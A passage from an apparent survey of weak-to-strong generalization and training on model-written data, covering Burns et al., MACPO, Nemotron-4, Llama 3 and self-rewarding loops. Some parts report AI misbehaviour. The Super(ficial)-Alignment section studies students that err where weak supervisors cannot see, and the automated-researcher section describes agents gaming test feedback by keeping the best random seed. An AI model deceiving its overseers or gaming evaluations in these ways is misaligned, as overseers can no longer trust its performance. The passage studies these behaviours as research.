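The student's accuracy also depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes. Suppose a teacher mislabels 30 percent of yes-or-no questions at random. A student that knows the subject cannot predict which labels are wrong, so it fits the data best by giving the correct answer a probability of 70 percent on every question. If it always picks the more probable answer, it will be right every time. But if the teacher instead mislabels every question with a double negative, the student can learn that pattern and repeat it. In Burns and colleagues' tests with artificial teachers, students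 did better when the errors were harder to imitate. A real weak model's errors are not purely random, and students trained on its labels did copy some of them. Larger students copied fewer than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to do so.

The student must also stop training before it copies its teacher too closely. With unlimited weak labels and a perfect fit, it would reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes and do no better than the teacher. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

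*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses this limit in linear regression, where the student learns from m labelled examples. Those examples can change the student in at most m independent directions, too few to reproduce the teacher exactly. An intermediate number of labels therefore works best, and too many can end the gain even when the models differ greatly in ability. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long on weak labels. It adds that the teacher must do well on new examples and have confidence that matches its accuracy. More weak data can thus help or hurt when the answers are unchecked, whereas in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where answers were checked, it was the main source of the gain.

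Burns and colleagues also caution that future models may imitate their supervisors' mistakes more readily than the students in their experiments did. GPT-4's pretraining included a vast amount of human writing but did not teach it to imitate small language models. A very capable model might therefore find it easy to predict what a human supervisor would say, mistakes included, and learn to do that instead of answering correctly.

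They also tried to address the worry that the pretraining data had contained the answers. They had AlexNet, an early image classifier, label pictures for a stronger model that had learned from images without any labels. The stronger model did considerably better than AlexNet, so a weak teacher can sometimes bring out an ability that was never shown directly in the pretraining data.

### Deciding which labels to trust

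Newer methods try to predict which of the teacher's labels are wrong. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train the strong model to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the weak label, which the method first adjusts slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as teacher and Qwen-14B as student, the accuracies were:

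| Test | Teacher | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 89.7% |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss made the student worse than GPT-2, and even the selective method recovered only 15 percent of the gap. The selective method also needs other datasets with correct answers, which the strong model practises on to learn to estimate its own accuracy.

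In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to estimate the probability that a weak model's answer is right, using the model's internal activity as it finishes the answer. The network learns from a labelled dataset, then scores answers to questions from other datasets, and the student trains only on the answers with the highest scores. On five multiple-choice tests, 98 percent of the selected labels were correct. With a 1-billion-parameter teacher from the OLMo 2 family, the 13-billion-parameter student averaged 73.8 percent before training, 74.7 with randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9 with the network's selected labels and 81.2 with correct labels.

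These results are close to perfect, but the paper measures recovery from the student's own untrained score, while Burns and colleagues measure it from the teacher's. On the same tests, the untrained Qwen3 14B scored 79.4, its 0.6-billion-parameter teacher scored 52.6, and the ceiling was 87.0. By Burns and colleagues' formula, the student would count as having recovered 78 percent of the gap before learning anything from the teacher.

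Choosing which labels to trust helped less in mathematics. Training on the trusted answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, which solved about 4 percent of the test problems, raised an 8-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 18.9 to 26.6 percent. Correct answers raised it to 27.4 percent, and a random selection of the teacher's answers raised it to 26.0 percent. Most of the gain therefore probably came from practising on such problems rather than from knowing which labels to trust.

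Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used each trained student to teach the next, larger one, and report that the gains grew along the chain. The trust network worked on new datasets with the same type of question but did worse when the format changed, such as from multiple choice to chess. Each new type of task would therefore need some correct answers of its own.

The largest improvement so far came from AI agents doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the student had four billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent over five more days, at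 a cost of about $18,000. One of the agents' simpler methods kept the half of the weak labels that best fitted the strong model's internal grouping of the examples, and recovered 75 percent.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap each attempt had recovered. The correct test labels therefore guided the search, although no student trained on them. Some agents exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored highest. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks that the agents had not used in the search, but another method failed on the programming tasks. When the team applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

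### Copying what the teacher learned

Most of these methods deal with labels, but an assistant has to write whole answers. A student that learns to write like a weaker model can get worse. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) avoids this by extracting what the weak model gained from its own preference tuning. It uses two copies of the weak model, from before and after that tuning, and scores each possible next token by:

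(1 − α) · log( p_after / p_before ) + α · log p_after

The first part is the same kind of ratio that DPO uses as a reward. If one token has a probability of 0.4 both before and after tuning, and another rises from 0.1 to 0.3, ordinary generation favours the first. The contrastive score with α at 0.5 favours the second, because tuning made it more likely. The method excludes tokens with a very low probability under the tuned model, since a rare token could otherwise get the highest score from its ratio alone.

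The strong model first imitates the resulting answers. It then goes through DPO, with those answers as the preferred ones and its own as the rejected ones. In the main tests, models with 3 billion parameters taught instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion. The scores are averages over two chat tests:

| Training of the strong model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
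| Weak model's answers, before its preference tuning | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Weak model's answers, with the confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| Weak model's answers, after its preference tuning | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive answers, imitation only | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Contrastive answers, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Burns and colleagues' methods greatly reduced the scores here. They had trained base models that had not yet learned the task, but the students here were already competent assistants, so training could make them worse. Plain imitation of the weak model also lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by 5 points, while the contrastive method barely lowered it.

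After ordinary DPO, the 3B Qwen model averaged 37.8 on the same chat tests, slightly more than the 7B model before training. The smaller model was therefore probably no weaker than its student at the skill it was teaching, and the knowledge it passed on came from the feedback used to tune it. After training, the student still scored far higher than its teacher. Gains were largest when the two models were close in size.

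Other methods from 2026 also transfer only what training changed in the weak model. *Allspark* (2026) describes one called Direct-OPD. The strong model writes its own answers, and the reward is the ratio of the weak model's probabilities for those answers after reinforcement learning to its probabilities before. The strong model therefore never has to imitate the weak model's writing.

### MACPO: teachers that improve with the student

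In most of these experiments the teacher stays fixed. Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MACPO*, let teachers and student train one another over several rounds. The student was Llama 2 70B, and the three teachers were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The teachers first learned from human-approved answers, and the student from the teachers' answers. Each round then had four steps:

1. All three teachers answer each question, and the student takes as its good example the answer it finds most predictable.
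2. The student answers the same questions, and its answers become the teachers' good examples.
3. A separate copy of each model, fine-tuned to behave badly, writes that model's bad examples. These copies never change.
4. DPO trains every model to favour the good examples over the bad ones.

Each model thus learns to adopt other models' good answers and to avoid its own characteristic bad ones. A reward model that played no part in the training scored the student on three sets of questions about helpfulness and safety:

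| | HH-Helpful | HH-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teachers only | 38.3 | 58.5 | 51.4 | 49.4 |
| Round 1 | 58.1 | 59.2 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Round 2 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 63.4 | 67.4 |
| Round 3 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 63.5 | 67.9 |

The average rose by 10 points in the first round, 8 in the second and half a point in the third, so the student had nearly stopped improving. Human evaluators also clearly preferred its answers to those of the best competing methods, so the scores are less likely to reflect only a quirk of the reward model.

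Using varied teachers kept the student improving. With a single teacher, the student got worse after the second round on all three sets. When the student learned from its own good answers instead of the teachers', its scores fell from the second round on. Freezing the teachers after their initial training also lowered the results. Lyu and colleagues call these declines collapse, but they measured average scores, not the loss of rare content, so the declines might only have been overtraining.

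The loop used human data as well as weak models' output. Human judgements had shaped the teachers at the start, and the copies that supplied the bad examples in every round had been trained on human-labelled bad answers. The confidence loss, which uses no bad examples, averaged 49.1, slightly below plain imitation.

### Errors where the teacher cannot see

An average score doesn't show where a student makes errors. A student might behave well on questions its teacher understands and badly on the rest, where the teacher would not notice. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) call this weak-to-strong deception in *Super(ficial)-Alignment* and test for it by giving students two conflicting goals.

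A weak model was trained on 4,000 human judgements about harmlessness, then labelled another 4,000 pairs of answers for a stronger model. In one version, the stronger model was also rewarded for favouring harmful answers. In a more realistic version, it also trained on 4,000 examples about helpfulness, since helpfulness sometimes conflicts with harmlessness. For comparison, another copy of the stronger model learned only about harmlessness.

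Yang and colleagues then looked at the test questions that the comparison copy got right and the conflicted student got wrong. They counted a model as knowing the answer to a question if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.75. The deception score is:

errors on questions that the strong model knows and the weak one does not / all errors caused by the conflict

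If the conflict causes 100 new errors and 30 of them are on such questions, the score is 0.3. Ideally, the score would be near zero, with the new errors occurring first on questions where the student already had low confidence in its answers.

In the reward-modelling tests, with students of up to 6.7 billion parameters, scores were around 0.2 or higher and rose as the gap between teacher and student widened. Some exceeded 0.5, mostly when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. The pattern was the same when the student was given only the teacher's preference between answers, without its confidence, and in further tests with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Most students in the reward-modelling tests were still better than their teachers at judging harmlessness, so their overall accuracy did not reveal the problem.

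Part of the rise in the deception score is expected by chance, because a stronger student knows more answers that its teacher does not know, so more of its errors will fall on those questions. But with GPT-2-XL as teacher, Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than the share of such questions, and concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

The experiment does not show intent, though, and a more ordinary explanation is possible. A weak teacher's labels are least certain and most often wrong on questions it does not know, so they influence the student least there. A competing goal will therefore have the most effect on those questions, whether or not the student can tell what its teacher knows. When Yang and colleagues removed the conflicting goal, students still made more errors in the teacher's blind spots than students trained on correct labels, but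 the researchers could not separate deception from the effect of the teacher's wrong labels.

This explanation would also account for why one remedy failed. The team kept only labels that were correct and that the teacher was confident about, but the deception scores did not fall. This filter removes bad labels from the teacher's blind spots but adds no correct ones, so no labels there counter the competing goal. Passing the labels through a model of intermediate strength partly lowered the scores. That model can supply correct labels for some of the examples in those blind spots.

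## NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B: two rounds of data from weaker models

Most of the experiments with weak teachers were research studies on a few narrow tasks. NVIDIA applied the idea to a large general assistant, Nemotron-4 340B, which it released in June 2024. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) calls the procedure iterative weak-to-strong alignment and credits Burns and colleagues' work as the inspiration. Language models generated over 98 percent of the data for fine-tuning and preference tuning, and people annotated only about 20,000 examples. NVIDIA classed models as weak or strong by their test scores, regardless of size.

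### Two rounds

The work ran alongside pretraining, so NVIDIA could fine-tune successive checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished base model.

1. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model from the French company Mistral AI, generated dialogues and preference data. NVIDIA trained a checkpoint of the 340B model on them. The resulting assistant, 340B-Interm-1-Instruct, outperformed Mixtral.
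2. 340B-Interm-1-Instruct generated the next set of data. NVIDIA trained a better checkpoint on it to produce 340B-Interm-2-Chat.

Each round started from a base model rather than the previous assistant, so a generator's errors could reach the next model only through the data.

Mixtral also wrote prompts. It listed broad topics and then subtopics, and NVIDIA added some collected by hand, for a total of 3,000. Mixtral wrote a question about each topic and then made it more specific, because the first versions were usually very short. For other prompts, it wrote instructions to go with web documents, or problems based on 17,000 mathematical and 12,000 programming keywords. NVIDIA also included prompts from real users. Mixtral's answers to the synthetic prompts scored higher for helpfulness than its answers to the real ones, which suggests the synthetic prompts were easier.

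One model wrote each dialogue, playing both the user and the assistant for three turns. NVIDIA gave the simulated user a personality and removed polite phrases such as "thanks", which real users seldom type. A reward model then scored each dialogue, and NVIDIA discarded those below a threshold.

### A weak generator with a strong judge

For preference tuning, several intermediate models responded to each prompt, and NVIDIA paired a correct response, as the preferred one, with an incorrect response, as the rejected one, whenever correctness could be checked. Problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets came with known answers. For prompts that asked for a certain format, such as three paragraphs, a short program could check the responses.

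Most prompts have no objective answer, so NVIDIA first used a language model to judge pairs of responses. It showed the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, and kept only the pairs on which the judge chose the same response both times. Later it switched to its own reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. On the hard chat comparisons in RewardBench, a test of judges, the reward model was right 87 percent of the time. The language-model judge was right 54 percent of the time, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

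*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) describes how NVIDIA built the reward model. About 1,000 people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and the team discarded about half of the annotations to remove unreliable ones. That left 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts. NVIDIA counts these as its "10,000 examples" of human preference data, but they contain about 64,000 sets of ratings. The team then trained the 340B base model to predict the five ratings.

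They also trained reward models on Llama 3 70B, which makes it possible to compare the effect of the ratings with that of the base model:

| Base model | Human data | Accuracy on hard chat comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | HelpSteer2 | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer2 | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer, the earlier version | 59.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | Open Assistant | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | HH-RLHF | 54.6% |

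Better human ratings added about 21 points to the judge's accuracy, and the stronger base model added about 7. The judge therefore depended heavily on people, even though people wrote very little of the training text. Nemotron-4's generator was weak, at least in the first round, but the later data passed through a judge that was built on the student's own base model and had a strong outside signal from human ratings.

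### The ceiling and the flywheel

NVIDIA concludes that the teacher "does not impose a ceiling on the student model". The first round offers limited support for this, since 340B-Interm-1-Instruct outperformed the Mixtral model that wrote its data. But its base model was already better than Mixtral's, and NVIDIA gives no scores for either intermediate assistant. NVIDIA also didn't train the same checkpoint on better data, as Burns and colleagues did to measure the ceiling, so its results don't show whether the student would have been much better with a better teacher.

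The report also claims that the process creates a "self-reinforcing flywheel effect", in which better models write better data, which then trains better models. NVIDIA attributes the improvement to a stronger base model and higher-quality data, but gives no figures that separate their effects. Further pretraining alone could have made the second assistant better than the first, even if Mixtral had written all the data again. The judge also changed during the project.

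Separating the causes would require two more training runs, with the same prompts, judge and number of examples throughout:

| | Data from Mixtral | Data from 340B-Interm-1-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | Round 1 | Not reported |
| Second checkpoint | Not reported | Round 2 |

Suppose the first assistant scored 7.0 on some test and the second 8.0. If the second checkpoint reached 7.8 with Mixtral's data, pretraining would account for 0.8 of the gain and the new data for only 0.2. If it reached 7.1, pretraining would account for only 0.1 and the new data for 0.9. Repeating the runs without the reward model would show how much depended on the human ratings.

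In the nearest published comparison, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on two datasets. The model scored 6.75 on MT-Bench after training on 56,000 crowd-written conversations from Open Assistant, and 7.96 after training on 100,000 conversations written mostly by Mixtral and an earlier aligned version of Nemotron-4 340B. Data can therefore matter a great deal when the base model stays the same. However, the experiment replaced human text of uneven quality with text from models, one of them much larger than Llama 3 70B, so it does not show that 340B-Interm-1-Instruct was a better teacher than Mixtral.

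### Three rounds of preference tuning

To make the final assistant, NVIDIA fine-tuned the model on 800,000 programming examples and then on 200,000 general ones, trained it with DPO on 160,000 comparisons, and finished with three rounds of a new method called reward-aware preference optimization (RPO).

DPO uses only the order of two answers, so it pushes them apart even when the rejected one is nearly as good. NVIDIA found that this led to overfitting. RPO instead tries to make the model's own preference match the difference in reward:

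β · log( p_new(preferred) / p_old(preferred) ) − β · log( p_new(rejected) / p_old(rejected) ) ≈ r(preferred) − r(rejected)

If the reward model scores two answers 3.9 and 3.7, the target is 0.2, which in the Bradley–Terry formula means a 55 percent chance of preferring the first. If the scores are 3.9 and 0.9, the target is 3, and the chance is 95 percent. Training therefore separates a good answer from a bad one much more than from another good one.

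NVIDIA describes one set of 300,000 comparisons for this stage. Each new round started from the previous round's model and used it as p_old, so the model could move further from its original starting point.

| | After DPO | RPO round 1 | RPO round 2 | RPO round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
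| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |

The first round produced nine tenths of the IFEval gain and the third produced none. Chat quality peaked in the second round, although a change of 0.09 is too small to mean much. Mathematics scores were still rising slowly. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its drop in the second round was only four problems and its rise in the third was eight. By the third round the gains on most tests were small or absent, although NVIDIA writes that the model "keeps improving" with more rounds.

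The jump on IFEval also calls for some caution, because the model had practised the skill that the test measures. NVIDIA had built many of its training prompts from IFEval's instruction templates and checked the answers with a program. MMLU hardly changed, as one would expect if preference tuning affects how a model answers more than what it knows.

These results look like a plateau rather than a collapse, though none of the tests measures variety. In a check that did not rely on the reward model, human evaluators compared the final assistant with a version of GPT-4 on 136 prompts. The assistant won 28 percent of the comparisons, lost 25 percent and tied the rest.

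### Llama 3 and code that has to run

Meta reported a less encouraging result a month later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training three sizes of Llama 3 on programming examples written by models. The versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved a lot when a larger model wrote the examples. But training the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, on its own examples was "not helpful (and can even degrade performance)".

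This is compatible with NVIDIA's claim about ceilings. NVIDIA's students had better base models than their teachers, whereas the 405B model was its own teacher. Its unchecked answers contained nothing it could not already produce, and some were wrong. Meta therefore added information from outside the model by running the code:

1. The model wrote a programming problem inspired by a random snippet of real code, then solved it.
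2. Standard programming tools checked the solution for errors such as bad syntax or undefined variables.
3. The model wrote tests, and Meta ran the solution against them.
4. If a check failed, the model received the error message and tried again.
5. Meta kept only the examples that passed every check, fine-tuned on them, and used the improved model for the next round.

This produced about a million dialogues. About 20 percent of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after correction. The model wrote its own tests and could change a failing test to fit its code, so a wrong solution could pass a test with the same mistake. Meta acknowledges that the method only approximates correctness, and does not compare the 405B model's scores with and without it.

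Where running code was impractical, Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade examples for correctness and style, and at first kept only those with full marks. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. Meta recovered the loss by revising the answers to some of the hardest problems until they passed.

Nemotron-4's programming data passed a weaker check, in which a language model judged whether each solution was correct. Training on this data still raised the model's HumanEval score from 57.3 to 70.7. But the finished assistant scored below all three open rivals in NVIDIA's comparison, although its base model had scored above two of them. This drop in rank may reflect weaker programming data, but the companies' methods also differed in many other ways.

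A more recent experiment also suggests that unchecked data has limits. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) fine-tuned a DeepSeek-V4 model on 3,000, 10,000 and 50,000 of its own examples of turning business problems into equations for a solver. Training helped with output formats, but the largest set was not consistently better than the middle one. Training on an uncleaned version of the 10,000 examples made the model worse on two tests, and the suspected cause was poorly verified examples that amplified the model's own errors.

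### Borrowed teachers

By 2025 and 2026, developers of open models often took their data from other companies' strong models. NVIDIA, for example, trained the 550-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, several MiniMax models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B generated about 3.5 million programming solutions for a student more than four times its size. It was the stronger model because it was a finished reasoning model, while the student was still only a base model.

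NVIDIA's checks have become stricter and more specific. For code that runs on graphics chips, it compiled each candidate, tested its numerical results and kept the fastest correct version. For repairs to real software, it rejected attempts in which the model never ran the tests or kept undoing its own edits. For chat, it still relied on a reward model to pick the best of several GLM-5 answers.

Data now also passes through several companies. *EngGPT2* (2026) used a synthetic NVIDIA dataset that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models wrote, and notes that models trained on it may have to follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B both writes the reasoning examples and grades them, so a systematic error could pass through both steps. *K2-Horizon* (2026) took most of its fine-tuning tasks and solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

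Alibaba still relied heavily on its own older models for Qwen3. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5 models wrote trillions of the 36 trillion pretraining tokens, in the form of textbooks, questions and code. Before reasoning training, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct removed problems whose answers were hard to check and those it could solve without reasoning step by step. QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, then wrote solutions for the 235-billion-parameter flagship to imitate. Alibaba removed wrong answers, guesses and repetitive text, and had people assess the problems that QwQ-32B consistently failed.

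### Less imitation, more reinforcement learning

Alibaba used few of these solutions and trained the flagship on them only briefly, so as not to limit what it could learn later. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers then raised the flagship's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 70.1 to 85.1 percent. Much of the flagship's ability therefore came from reinforcement learning, after the older model's solutions had taught it a way of working through problems.

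NVIDIA came to a similar view in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), where it writes that distillation "inherently sets an upper bound on the student's performance", especially if the student has the better base model. This seems to contradict its claim of the year before. The evidence was its largest model, Ultra, which learned reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1:

| Test | Ultra after imitation | DeepSeek-R1 | Final Ultra, after reinforcement learning |
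|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.4 | 71.5 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 60.6 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

"Inherently" is too strong, because Burns and colleagues' students did outperform their teachers through imitation alone, though only on short labels. The two NVIDIA reports also describe different situations. Nemotron-4's teacher was weak compared with the student's base model, and preference tuning followed the imitation. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the best open reasoning models of its time, so a student had less room to surpass it by copying its solutions.

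A weaker model still helped select problems for reinforcement learning. Llama-Nemotron Super, with 49 billion parameters, tried each problem eight times, and NVIDIA discarded those it solved at least six times. The remaining problems were hard enough to help train Ultra, which has 253 billion parameters. NVIDIA also began this stage from an earlier fine-tuned checkpoint, even though later ones had higher scores, because more training by imitation left less to gain from reinforcement learning.

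The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a loop in which correct solutions from preliminary reinforcement learning become examples for the next fine-tuning run.

Nemotron 3 Ultra has a different kind of loop. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist teachers, for areas such as software engineering and search, and used them to grade the student's own answers one token at a time:

reward for a token = log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)

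The reward is +0.69 if the student gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, and −1.39 if the student gives it 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1. This is called on-policy distillation because the student learns from its own text, which lets it correct the mistakes it actually makes. Many of the teachers were versions of the same model with extra training in one area, and in software engineering, hidden tests checked the model's work. After the first round, NVIDIA trained some new teachers from the improved student, reused the earlier ones and repeated the process once.

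## Models that write and grade their own training data

NVIDIA's loop still needed a judge trained on human ratings. In self-rewarding training, a single model writes the answers, grades them and learns from the grades. This can work because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. A model that answers a question well one time in four, and can pick out that answer, can learn to answer well more often. But a model that can't identify an answer as wrong may both write it and give it a high grade.

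### Three rounds on Llama 2 70B

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested the idea at Meta. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on two small sets from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. One set had 3,200 good answers. The other had 1,630 examples of grading. To make these, a fine-tuned copy of the model wrote a justification and a score for each answer, and the team kept the scores that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. The resulting model then entered the loop:

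1. Llama 2-Chat 70B, a separate model that never changes, writes new prompts from a few examples.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer three times, with up to one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The average is the answer's reward.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest rewards form a preference pair, unless they tie.
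5. DPO on these pairs produces the next model.

In a side experiment, the current model also wrote the prompts. Round 1 in the paper is the initial fine-tuning, so only rounds 2 and 3 used the model's own grades.

| | Fine-tuned on good answers only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (wins against GPT-4 Turbo) | – | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
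| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.7 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Average answer length in characters | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Judging: pairs ranked as people ranked them | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

The answers improved in both self-graded rounds. The researchers also compared answers to 50 instructions, without knowing which model had written each answer, and reached the same conclusion as GPT-4. The gains were largest in areas such as writing and the humanities, and small in mathematics and reasoning. Yuan and colleagues infer that the training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has.

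Of the 16.6-point gain in judging shown in the table, 13.6 points came from the grading examples based on human rankings. The two self-graded rounds added 3 points, on a test with only 541 examples. Any improvement in those rounds is notable, because their new training data contained no examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is itself a kind of instruction, so a model that follows instructions better also grades better. The wording of the grading prompt mattered a great deal. Before any training in grading, the model agreed with people on 65.1 percent of pairs when it was told to add up points, but on only 26.6 percent when it was told to choose among five descriptions of quality.

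The loop also relied on more outside help than its name implies. People had ranked the answers used to make the grading examples, and another model wrote the prompts. In each round, Anthropic's Claude 2 compared answers from successive checkpoints to help decide when to stop training.

### I-SHEEP by round

In I-SHEEP, the loop that Liang and colleagues built, the model uses its grades to filter examples for imitation, not to form preference pairs. The rounds had opposite effects on the factual knowledge of large and small models, as measured by TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

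| | IFEval, 72B model | AlpacaEval, 72B model | TriviaQA, 72B model | IFEval, 7B model | TriviaQA, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 58.1 | – | 51.0 |
| Round 1 | 35.7 | 6.6 | 60.8 | 28.5 | 45.8 |
| Round 2 | 37.3 | 9.1 | 61.6 | 30.1 | 42.8 |
| Round 3 | 41.2 | 10.5 | 62.0 | 29.2 | 40.5 |
| Round 4 | 42.1 | 11.2 | 70.4 | – | – |
| Round 5 | 44.6 | 11.8 | 70.1 | – | – |
| Round 6 | 42.3 | 11.6 | 70.0 | – | – |

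The 7B model lost trivia accuracy in every round, and the 1.8B model's accuracy fell from 31.2 to 12.5 in three rounds. Each round restarted from the same base model, so the damage cannot have built up in the parameters and must have passed through the training data, which came each time from a model that already did worse on trivia. Part of the drop may reflect a change in how the models word their answers rather than lost knowledge.

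The 72B model's gain in trivia is also less impressive than it looks, because the base model scored 71.3 after training once on its own unfiltered data, higher than in any round of I-SHEEP. But the model trained on unfiltered data scored only 33.6 on IFEval, so I-SHEEP's rounds did help with following explicit instructions.

Self-grading seems to have contributed to that improvement. Without it, the 72B model reached 37.5 on IFEval in the third round, compared with 41.1 when it graded each answer for both quality and how well it followed the prompt. The difference is about 20 of the test's 541 prompts. With perplexity filtering instead, the score fell from 36.6 in the first round to 33.3 in the third.

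### Losses in the third round

Other loops stopped sooner. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B and Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, both of which had already had one round of DPO on labelled preference pairs. It compared two ways for a model to grade its own answers. One used Yuan and colleagues' grading instructions. The other, called DICE, needed no instructions. It used the ratio that takes the place of the reward in DPO, which compares the model's probability for an answer with its predecessor's, so an answer earned a high reward if the last round of training had made it more likely. In each round the model wrote 16 answers per prompt, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

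The results below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which estimate how often a model would beat its opponent if their answers were equally long.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, grading instructions | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, DICE | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
| Zephyr, grading instructions | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
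| Zephyr, DICE | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |

With Llama and the grading instructions, the third round erased all the earlier gains. DICE kept only a small part of its gains on either model, even though every round of its training data included some of the original labelled pairs.

Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round caused the fall in the first row. They also suggest that whole-number scores from 0 to 5 are too coarse to separate good answers. If three of the 16 answers all score 5, the choice among them is arbitrary, and such ties become more common as the answers improve. A growing preference for long answers probably did not cause the fall, because the pairs in that loop needed no correction for length and the ordinary win rate also fell, from 22.4 to 19.8.

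### How answers grow longer

A judge that favours long answers passes this bias into the training data when it chooses between answers of similar quality. If the longer answer scores 4.2 and the shorter one 4.0, training on this pair pushes the model towards longer answers. In the next round the model writes longer answers, and the judge again picks the longest. Suppose the bias stays constant, so that the preferred answers are always 30 percent longer than the model's average, and each round raises the average to match them. An average of 1,000 characters then grows to 1,300, 1,690 and 2,197 over three rounds.

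In the first round of DICE with Zephyr, the preferred answers averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones before any correction. Chen and colleagues think this length bias probably began with people, who tend to favour wordier answers when they label preference data.

Using a separate model as the judge doesn't prevent answers from growing too long. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds with a 34-billion-parameter reward model as judge. Without a length penalty, answers reached about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's, and contained pointless repetition. The model won 57.6 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, or 45.5 percent after adjusting for length. (The paper's text gives the adjusted rate as 12 percent, but 12 points is the gap between the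 two rates in its results table.) On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the model scored 18.1 after three rounds without a penalty, compared with 22.1 after ordinary DPO on the first set of pairs.

Liu and colleagues added a length term to the DPO formula:

P(recorded choice) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + α · d))

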